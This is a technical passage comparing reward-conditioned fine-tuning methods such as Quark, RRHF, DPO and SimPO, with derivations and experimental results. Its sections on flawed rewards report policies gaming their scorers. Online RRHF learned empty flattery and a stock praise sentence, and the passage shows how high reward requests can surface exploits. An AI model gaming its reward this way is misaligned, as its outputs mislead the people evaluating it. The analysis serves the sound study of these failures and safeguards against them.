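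Its average quality is easy to work out. The best of $n$ samples falls below percentile $u$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $u^n$. The density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\text{mean percentile} = \frac{n}{n+1}, \qquad \text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last column below shows how often each ideal policy writes something that the best fifth would exclude.

| Target | Mean percentile | KL (nats) | From the lower 80% |
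|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 33% |
| Best of 9 | 0.90 | 1.31 | 13% |
| Best of 12 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 7% |
| Top half ($K=2$) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Top fifth ($K=5$) | 0.90 | 1.61 | 0% |
| Top tenth ($K=10$) | 0.95 | 2.30 | 0% |

Best-of-12 stays slightly closer to the original model than the top fifth does and reaches a higher average. Best-of-9 matches the top fifth's average with a KL divergence of 1.31. The cut-off is less efficient because it boosts a response at the 81st percentile as much as one at the 99th. But 7% of best-of-12's responses fall below the cut-off. For a task like avoiding insults, where a few bad outputs matter more than the average, the cut-off may be the better target.

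The 0.90 figure also depends on having a large pool of samples for each prompt. With only five samples, the best fifth is a single response, and its mean percentile is 0.83. In that case, Quark's best reward token and RRHF's cross-entropy term would train the policy on the same text. The methods would differ only in how they use the other four responses.

### Where the ideal breaks down

These figures assume independent samples from one fixed model, a perfect fit and a separate ranking for each prompt. Neither method works that way.

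Quark ranks all prompts together, so the scaling factor varies from prompt to prompt. If 60% of a harmless prompt's continuations earn the best token, conditioning moves the policy only 0.51 nats. If 2% of a provocative prompt's continuations earn it, the ideal policy makes them 50 times more likely and moves 3.91 nats. So the policy must change most on the prompts with the fewest good examples. Quark's pool also holds samples from every round, so $p(y \mid x)$ describes a mixture of old and new policies. The KL penalty blends in a little of the original model.

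In RRHF's main experiments, the six candidates for each prompt came from beam search and an existing dataset, so they were not independent samples from one model. Each prompt's set of candidates was also fixed, so a policy that fit it perfectly would reproduce the best candidate word for word rather than sample from the best-of-n distribution. Both methods depend on the policy generalizing across prompts, which the formulas leave out.

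### When asking for a high reward fails

Researchers first studied the limits of this approach in games and robotics, where a return is the total reward from an episode. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that asking for a return works under three conditions. The outcome of each action must be nearly certain, the training data must cover the requested return, and the request must be kept consistent by subtracting rewards already earned. The shortfall is then at most

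$$\mathbb{E}[f] - J \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $f$ is the requested return and $J$ is the average return that the policy achieves. The chance that an action has an unusual outcome is at most $\epsilon$, at least a share $\alpha$ of episodes from each starting point reach the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. With no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy gets what the user requests. To get the best possible result, the user must also know what return to ask for.

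*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how luck can mislead a policy conditioned on reward. One action always gives a reward of 10, while another gives 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Every episode with a reward of 100 contains the second action, so a policy conditioned on 100 chooses it too and receives an average reward of 1.

Choosing a better target doesn't always help. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Each action accounts for half of all successes, so a policy conditioned on success picks each one half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, well above the data's 18% but far below the 90% it would reach by always picking the good action.

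Text generation avoids most of this problem. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and Quark gives the whole continuation a single reward, so the reward can vary by chance only if the scorer is inconsistent. A frozen classifier gives the same text the same score every time, but human raters don't, so a response that divides them may receive the highest reward token more often than one they all find fairly good.

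Quark also spares developers from guessing what reward is achievable, since its best token always labels a fixed share of the pool.

Coverage is harder to guarantee. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the reward lost to an imperfect fit. For a single action, the bound reduces to $\sqrt{2L}/\alpha$, where $L$ is the average KL divergence between the ideal policy and the learned one, and $\alpha$ is the share of a prompt's samples that earn the best token. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $L = 0.0002$, the loss is at most 0.1 when $\alpha$ is 20%. When $\alpha$ is 2%, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

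Long tasks make coverage much worse. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a game without randomness in which learning a better policy than the one in the data takes about $10^{H/2}$ episodes. This happens because the method learns from totals for whole episodes rather than from individual steps. RRHF has the same limit because it also learns from scores for whole responses. If none of the candidates for a hard prompt is good, the cross-entropy term trains the policy on the least bad one.

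### What imitating successes optimises

These results explain when conditioning finds the best policy, but not what it does otherwise. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) answers that question for any method that imitates successful attempts, including rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune a model on only its best outputs.

For a single action, the result takes a few lines. Let $Q(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ counts as a success, and let $\rho$ be the model's overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on success multiplies the probability of $y$ by $Q(y)/\rho$. The new success rate is

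$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]}{\rho} = \rho\,(1 + I), \qquad I = \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\rho^2}$$

Russo calls $I$ the action-influence. It measures how much the chance of success depends on which response the model chooses. It also equals the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old, another measure of distance between distributions, so the relative improvement equals the distance the policy moves by this measure.

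For Quark's best fifth with a consistent scorer, $\rho$ is 0.2 and $Q$ is either 0 or 1. The variance is 0.16, so $I$ is 4 and the success rate rises from 20% to 100%. But when the choice is between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. RRHF's ranking loss would do no better with labels that noisy, because if a pair's labels contradict each other, the average loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

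With a perfect fit, success conditioning never lowers the success rate. It can fail only by barely changing the policy, which developers can detect without generating or scoring new samples. For text, Russo shows that a policy with an excess loss of $\Delta$ has a success rate within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the ideal. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points therefore requires an excess loss of no more than 0.02 nats for the whole response, or 0.0002 nats per token for a 100-token response. Real models are unlikely to fit that closely, but the bound describes the worst case, so the actual difference may be smaller.

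The method also limits how much a response's probability can grow in one round. Imitating the best fifth makes no response more than five times as likely, and imitating the best of $n$ makes none more than $n$ times as likely. An excellent answer that the model writes once in a million attempts would still appear at most once in 200,000. This helps explain why fresh samples mattered so much in Quark's ablations, since each new round starts from an already improved policy. Russo also shows that if developers draw new samples after every update, imitating successes moves the policy in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. Frequent sampling therefore makes supervised conditioning more like reinforcement learning.

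A stricter definition of success can speed up learning, but only up to a point. Russo gives an example with 100 options whose rewards vary. One option averages 0.9 and rarely strays far from it, while the other 99 average 0.5 and usually land near 0 or 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the good option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical other option 30%. If success means a reward above 0.99, those rates fall to 1.5% and 6.4%, so conditioning on success favours the wrong options. Quark makes its definition stricter when it uses more quantiles. This doesn't risk favouring the wrong samples if the scorer is consistent, but it might with human ratings.

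In this theory, training on only the best samples and training on all samples with labels ideally produce the same result. Any difference between them has to come from limited data and imperfect models, so experiments are needed to find out whether the bad samples help.

### A number in the prompt

The experiment closest to a comparison of the two approaches comes from Nvidia. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, took about 100,000 existing responses, scored them with a reward model, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them in three ways:

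- Conditional alignment put the numeric score in front of each response and trained on all of them.
- Filtering trained only on responses with above-average scores.
- Reward-weighted regression trained on everything but gave high-scoring responses more weight.

They also trained a PPO model on the same prompts. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10.

| Method | Vicuna questions | MT-Bench questions | Average | GPU hours |
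|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditional alignment matched PPO with about 9% of the computation, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not fully optimised their PPO system. Conditional alignment also beat filtering by a full point. In their manual ranking, conditional alignment and PPO again came out best, but filtering came ahead of SFT. They judged richness, clarity and friendliness, but not whether the answers were true.

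Conditional alignment's lead over filtering doesn't prove that the bad samples helped. Filtering kept roughly the top half of the data, which by the earlier calculation gives a mean percentile of only 0.75 in the ideal case, while the prompt for conditional alignment specified an extremely high score. A fair test would have made the filter equally selective. Length may also have mattered, since model judges tend to favour long answers. In one published example, the filtered and SFT models answered in a sentence or two, while conditional alignment and PPO wrote much more. The judging prompt, as printed, also showed GPT-4 all five answers at once, with conditional alignment's first and SFT's last.

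Hu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and most lay between −2.5 and 2.5. Their most surprising choice was to request a score of 5.0 at generation time. If the rewards followed a bell curve, only about one response in 3.5 million would score that high, so the training data would probably contain none. The Bayes formula gives no useful answer for such a request, because it divides by a probability of practically zero.

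The request worked anyway, presumably because the model had learned that larger numbers come before better answers. In its training data, answers after 1.0 were better than those after 0.0, and answers after 2.0 were better still. The model had already learned in pretraining that 5.0 is a larger number. Hu and colleagues give the example of a question about time management. At 5.0 the model gave a list of tips, at 0.0 it replied with a question, and at −5.0 it wrote a garbled request for Python code.

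Quark's tokens don't allow this kind of extrapolation, since no token stands for anything better than the top quantile. That rules out a possible improvement, but it also keeps developers from relying on requests that the training data doesn't cover.

### Written feedback instead of a score

Labels can also be written critiques, as in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They put a critique in front of each response during training, then use a favourable one, such as "correct and clear", at generation time. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy.

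Conditioning on praise is the ideal solution to the KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective behind DPO when $\beta = 1$ and the reward is $r = \log p(\text{praise} \mid x, y)$. The objective's solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, which becomes the Bayes formula with these choices. The same holds for conditioning on Quark's best token if the reward is zero above the cut-off and minus infinity below it.

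Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on maths and general reasoning. The offline stage used one correct and one incorrect response per prompt, each with feedback from GPT-5-nano. In the online stage, which they call bootstrapping, the model answered new prompts with praise in front, and GPT-5-nano wrote fresh feedback for further training. This is nearly the same loop as Quark's, with sentences instead of tokens. The baselines were GRPO, trained on numeric scores from the same judge, and rejection sampling, which kept only correct answers. The figures are average accuracy:

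| Training | Five maths tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional with bootstrapping | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Written feedback with bootstrapping did as well as the best numeric method, though leads of 0.3 points are too small to mean much. GRPO might have done better if a program had checked the answers instead of a small language model scoring them. As with Quark, sampling mattered most, since offline training raised maths accuracy by 1.8 points and bootstrapping added another 9.9.

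Filtering beat offline conditioning here, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. But this filter kept only correct answers, while theirs kept anything above average. When developers can reliably identify good answers, also training on the bad ones seems to add little at first. It may have other benefits, though. In Quark's ablations, training on the best quantile alone made the text much less varied.

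The feedback in the prompt clearly affected the model's answers. On one maths test, the model solved 68.5% of problems when prompted with fully positive feedback and 17.1% with fully negative feedback, compared with 63.8% before training. When the feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code. An ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen was more accurate but hardly responded to the feedback, scoring between 76% and 78% whichever kind the prompt contained.

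Written feedback carries more information than a score, and some of that information can have unwanted effects. When the praise included "concise", the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and trained on those answers. Its responses kept shrinking until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that models trained this way may also learn to follow incorrect critiques. They add that nobody has yet formally established when written feedback improves on scores.

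### The methods side by side

The table describes each method as its developers mainly used it. "Models loaded" is the number of models needed for the training updates, not for scoring the samples.

| | RRHF | Quark | Numeric scores (Hu and colleagues) | Written feedback (Luo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bad samples | Ranked below better ones | Examples for the lower tokens | Examples for low scores | Examples for critical feedback |
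| Comparison | Within each prompt | Across all prompts | Across all prompts, on one scale | None, each response gets its own critique |
| Models loaded | Policy | Policy and reference model | Policy | Policy |
| Sampling | Before training | Repeated, with the best token | None, uses existing responses | Before training, then repeated with praise |
| Control at generation | None | Choice of $K$ levels | Any number | Any sentence |

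RRHF is the lightest of the methods that generate their own samples, but developers have to decide what counts as a good response before training. Quark lets them choose a reward level after training, which is useful for generating examples at each level.

No published experiment seems to compare RRHF with Quark on the same samples and rewards. Their original experiments don't provide this comparison because they used different models, tasks and scorers. *Click* (2023) comes close by applying a ranking loss to the kind of task Quark addresses. It lowers the likelihood of whole texts with an unwanted attribute relative to texts without it, and chooses the pairs by how likely the model is to generate them. But its loss includes a margin, which RRHF's does not, so even a direct comparison between Click and Quark wouldn't establish how RRHF would perform.

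## What goes wrong when the reward is flawed or pursued too hard?

RRHF and Quark both treat a high reward as a sign of good text, so if the scorer overrates some kind of text, both train the policy to write more of it. A ranking loss can also damage a policy's writing even when every ranking is correct, because it controls only the relative probabilities the policy gives to responses.

### RRHF with online sampling

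Yuan and colleagues also tried an online version of RRHF that updated the sampling policy to the latest one every 32 training steps. This raised Alpaca's mean reward from −1.18 to 0.34, far above the −1.03 of ordinary RRHF, but perplexity rose from 14.3 to 63.8. The responses became friendly but empty, like "That sounds great! I appreciate your help. Thanks for your help! You're welcome!" By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply that people would prefer such a reply to one of the dataset's preferred responses about 83% of the time.

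Online sampling gives a policy many more chances to find flaws in the reward model than offline sampling does. If one response in 10,000 is empty flattery that the reward model overrates, one round of imitating the best of four samples can raise its share to at most one in 2,500, but after seven rounds it could make up most responses. Offline training ran for up to 3,600 steps, and an online run of that length would replace the sampling model more than 100 times.

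A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 restored sensible text, with a perplexity of 19.76 and a mean reward of −0.86. That reward is still higher than PPO's −1.03 and RRHF's best offline result, −0.94. RRHF uses only the order of the rewards, so the penalty can work only by changing which response ranks higher. Suppose an empty reply scores 0.4 and a sensible one 0.1, and their total log-probabilities are 50 and 10 higher under the policy than under the reference model. The penalties are 0.5 and 0.1, so the rewards become −0.1 and 0, and the sensible reply now ranks higher.

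With the penalty, RRHF loses much of its simplicity. Online RRHF already needs the reward model during training, and the penalty adds a reference model, so the value model is the only one of PPO's models it does without. Yuan and colleagues call this "contrary to our original intention" and recommend the offline version when resources are limited.

### One sentence of praise

Yuan and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews in a positive tone. The model received up to 64 tokens of a real review and wrote up to 48 more. A DistilBERT sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The online version updated its sampling model every 128 steps.

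| Method | KL coefficient | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.539 | 35.47 |
| PPO | 0 | 0.796 | 42.92 |
| RRHF, fixed samples | – | 0.861 | 32.08 |
| RRHF, online | 0 | 0.990 | 32.08 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.626 | 35.05 |
| RRHF, online | 0.1 | 0.635 | 32.09 |

Online RRHF without a KL penalty learned to add "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone" to different reviews, even though it had clearly the best figures, with a nearly perfect reward and no loss of fluency. In one review, the model added the sentence twice after a joke about a gynaecological experiment gone wrong. With the KL penalty, RRHF's lead over PPO almost disappeared.

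Yuan and colleagues think the stock sentence may explain how the reward rose so high while perplexity stayed normal. A common, grammatical sentence is easy to predict, and perplexity doesn't measure repetition across reviews. The perplexity measurement also looks doubtful. All the RRHF runs had perplexities between 32.077 and 32.088, although their rewards ranged from 0.635 to 0.990. Models that write such different text are unlikely to have such similar perplexities, so the figure may not have depended much on what they wrote.

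Perplexity indicated a problem in the dialogue experiment but not in this one, and both times the researchers identified the problem by reading samples. Counting distinct phrases across many reviews would probably have revealed the stock sentence. The reward could not show either problem, because the policy had learned to increase that reward.

### What a ranking loss leaves free

Probability can also move to responses that nobody scored. In the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, a policy trained with DPO could give the unscored response a probability of 0.9. They also prove that the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise DPO's loss.

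To test this, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using comparisons that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model overrated some of the missing responses too, but the KL penalty kept the policy from favouring them.

DPO can fail in even simpler conditions. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes training on a single prompt with responses of one token each. The preferred token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in every run. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

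RRHF's cross-entropy term rules out the bad policy in the three-response example, but it protects less with real responses. A 20-token response with an average log-probability of −1.0 has a total probability of about two in a billion, so nearly all the probability lies on other responses, and the cross-entropy doesn't depend on how that probability is divided among them. At a typical position, the best response's token has a probability of about 0.37, and the loss is the same whether the other 0.63 goes to sensible alternatives or to nonsense. Quark's KL penalty does depend on where the rest goes, because it compares the probability of every token in the vocabulary with the reference model's.

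The cross-entropy term reliably makes the preferred response more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on summaries with a range of losses. The preferred response's log-probability rose with RRHF and three other methods that directly reward its likelihood. DPO and SimPO made both the preferred and rejected responses less likely.

But the same term can also raise the bad response's score, which works against the goal of suppressing bad text. In the earlier example of two responses with overlapping gradients, which uses invented numbers, the ranking loss alone lowered the better response's score by $\eta$ and the worse one's by $4\eta$. If we add a cross-entropy term averaged over tokens, the better response's score rises by $3\eta$ and the worse one's by $\eta$. If the cross-entropy is instead summed over 20 tokens, the scores rise by $79\eta$ and $96\eta$, so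 the worse response gains more than the better one.

### Tests of losses without a reference model

RRHF's length-normalised score and its lack of a reference model have come under closer study since 2025, mostly through SimPO, which shares both. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that SimPO's loss follows from a form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy, or randomness in the policy's output, instead of penalising distance from a reference model. Length normalisation and the margin are practical additions to this derivation. The ideal policy under the entropy objective is

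$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. The ideal policy under a KL penalty has the extra factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Suppose a fluent response and a garbled one both fool the scorer into a reward of 2, and the reference model considers the fluent one a million times more likely. The KL-penalised policy keeps those odds, while the entropy-based one makes the two responses equally likely.

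Çağatan and Akgün then tested the entropy objective online, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training with a KL penalty was stable, but the entropy version over-optimised at every size. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably. The 2.8-billion model still over-optimised and failed to beat its SFT starting point, even at a twentieth of the rate.

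The 1-billion-parameter model did about as well with no entropy bonus, so the bonus was not what kept the stable runs stable. It may even make things worse. A KL penalty discourages drift because it grows as the policy drifts away, but an entropy bonus rewards drift because it grows as the policy's own responses become less likely. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus rises from 0.1 to 0.3 as the average log-probability falls from −1 to −3. Reversing the bonus's sign stabilised the smallest model at the higher learning rate, but not the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

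Training on fixed data did not fully prevent over-optimisation. Offline SimPO over-optimised on the 1-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with every margin tested, and larger margins made it worse, but it worked well at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting once, on one task, so the odd behaviour of the middle-sized model could be due to chance, but the contrast with the KL penalty was large.

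Afanasyev and Iov (2026) found in *SLIME* that offline SimPO could leave a model worse than SFT. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. On Llama 3.2 3B, SimPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 4.56 to 4.22. On Gemma 3 4B, it raised MT-Bench slightly but cut the Arena-Hard score from 7.6 to 0.7. They used the same SimPO settings for all three models, so careful tuning might have avoided some of these losses.

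The SLIME loss looks like an extended RRHF. It has a likelihood term for the preferred response and a ranking term that falls to zero once the preferred response leads by a set margin. It adds a third term, which RRHF lacks, to stop individual tokens in the rejected response from becoming extremely unlikely, since bad responses contain plenty of normal language. On Gemma, SLIME scored 6.15 on MT-Bench. Removing the likelihood term, which RRHF also has, lowered the score to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any part. Removing the protection for rejected tokens lowered it to 5.74.

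The most extreme failure comes from *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026). They trained Llama 2 7B to rank lists of four responses about driving, using the Plackett–Luce loss on length-normalised log-probabilities. The trained model picked the best response in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample. Fourteen of the 17 pretrained models they tested collapsed in a similar way, though some did so only after longer training, up to six times the standard amount.

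Li and colleagues traced the collapse to the vector from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Training shifted this vector in nearly the same direction at every position, for both good and bad responses. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 points per token but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 on average, so it had little effect on the ranking loss. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not.

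How hard a loss pushes depends on its "demand", the lead per token at which its push has nearly vanished. The demand was about 42 for the loss that caused the collapse, 2.4 for SimPO and 0.3 for DPO. Li and colleagues did not test RRHF's ranking loss, but its demand is zero because it stops pushing once a pair is in order. RRHF is therefore probably much less prone to this collapse, at least with fixed samples. With online sampling, new misordered pairs can keep the loss active.

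A likelihood term like RRHF's also helped, though it reduced bad outputs more than it fixed their cause. After three times the standard training, only 2% of the samples were repetitive or nearly empty, but of the probability moved away from the model's original predictions, 70.6% still went to a single token. On UltraFeedback, a reward model scored this version's responses higher than the original model's on 64% of prompts, close to DPO's 66% to 68%.

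Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked unseen responses better tended to write responses with a lower win rate under the reward model (correlation −0.78).

But a falling likelihood isn't always harmful. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes much of the change in likelihood under losses such as DPO to a small set of outlier tokens, which would explain how responses can improve while the preferred examples become less likely. Even so, adding a term to preserve the length-normalised probability of both the preferred and rejected responses gave DPO and SimPO a better balance between response quality and general ability.

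### Errors that reward tokens inherit

Quark's reward tokens represent only the scorer's ratings. In the toxicity experiment, the best token marks text that Perspective rated as harmless, and those ratings may be wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective reflects some social biases and that their trained models inherit them.

Suppose a tenth of the texts in Quark's pool mention a minority group. All of these are harmless, but the classifier often misclassifies the group's name as an insult, so only 5% of them get the best token, compared with 21.7% of the others. With five quantiles, texts about the group then make up 0.1 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 2.5% of those with the best token. A policy that learns this distribution perfectly mentions the group a quarter as often as before, while its measured toxicity falls. Later rounds sample from this policy, so mentions of the group could become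 rarer still.

RRHF avoids one form of this bias. If a prompt is about the group, the classifier may lower the scores of all the responses by a similar amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Quark ranks responses across prompts, so it would put most of these in the lower quantiles. But RRHF would still learn to prefer a response that avoids the group's name over one that uses it.

Asking for a higher reward can make a scorer's errors more prominent. Suppose the rewards of ordinary texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one text in 1,000 exploits a flaw that adds 3 to its reward. Exploits make up about 0.5% of the top fifth of texts, 10% of those with rewards above 2.5 and 83% of those above 4. A model that conditions on numeric scores, like the one Hu and colleagues asked for a 5.0, could therefore respond to an extreme request with an exploit.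 It could also produce good text or nonsense, because the training data don't determine what a reward beyond their range means.

Quark's best token rules out such extreme requests, but the standard for that token rises during training, which could have a similar effect. After enough rounds, the top fifth could consist of texts that were once extremely rare, including some that exploit flaws in the reward.

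### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Helps against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed samples | Repeated searching for flaws in the scorer | Flaws already present in the samples, and drift towards unscored text |
| KL penalty | Text that the reference model would rarely write | Biases in the scorer, if the penalty is light |
| Cross-entropy on the best response | Good responses becoming less likely | Imitation of an overrated response |
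| Training on all quantiles | Loss of fluency and variety | Errors in the labels |
| Human checks | Errors in the scorer and misleading metrics | Rare failures |

A KL penalty is the most direct protection against the empty replies and stock praise that online RRHF produced, but it does little to reduce bias. In the minority-group example, Quark's penalty at its usual strength mixes about 5% of the original model back in, which raises the group's share of mentions only from 2.5% to 2.9%. A stronger penalty would restore more of these mentions, but also more of the toxic text that Quark is meant to reduce.

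Training on all quantiles keeps the policy's language varied, but it doesn't correct the label of a text that the scorer put in the wrong quantile.

Only a judgement independent of the scorer can reveal that kind of mistake. Lu and colleagues used human raters for this. They expect Quark to improve as classifiers become more accurate and inclusive. How many samples people need to read depends on the failure. A handful is enough to notice that every film review contains the same sentence. But if one continuation in 700 is toxic, roughly the rate after Quark's training, someone who reads 100 continuations has an 87% chance of seeing no toxic ones.
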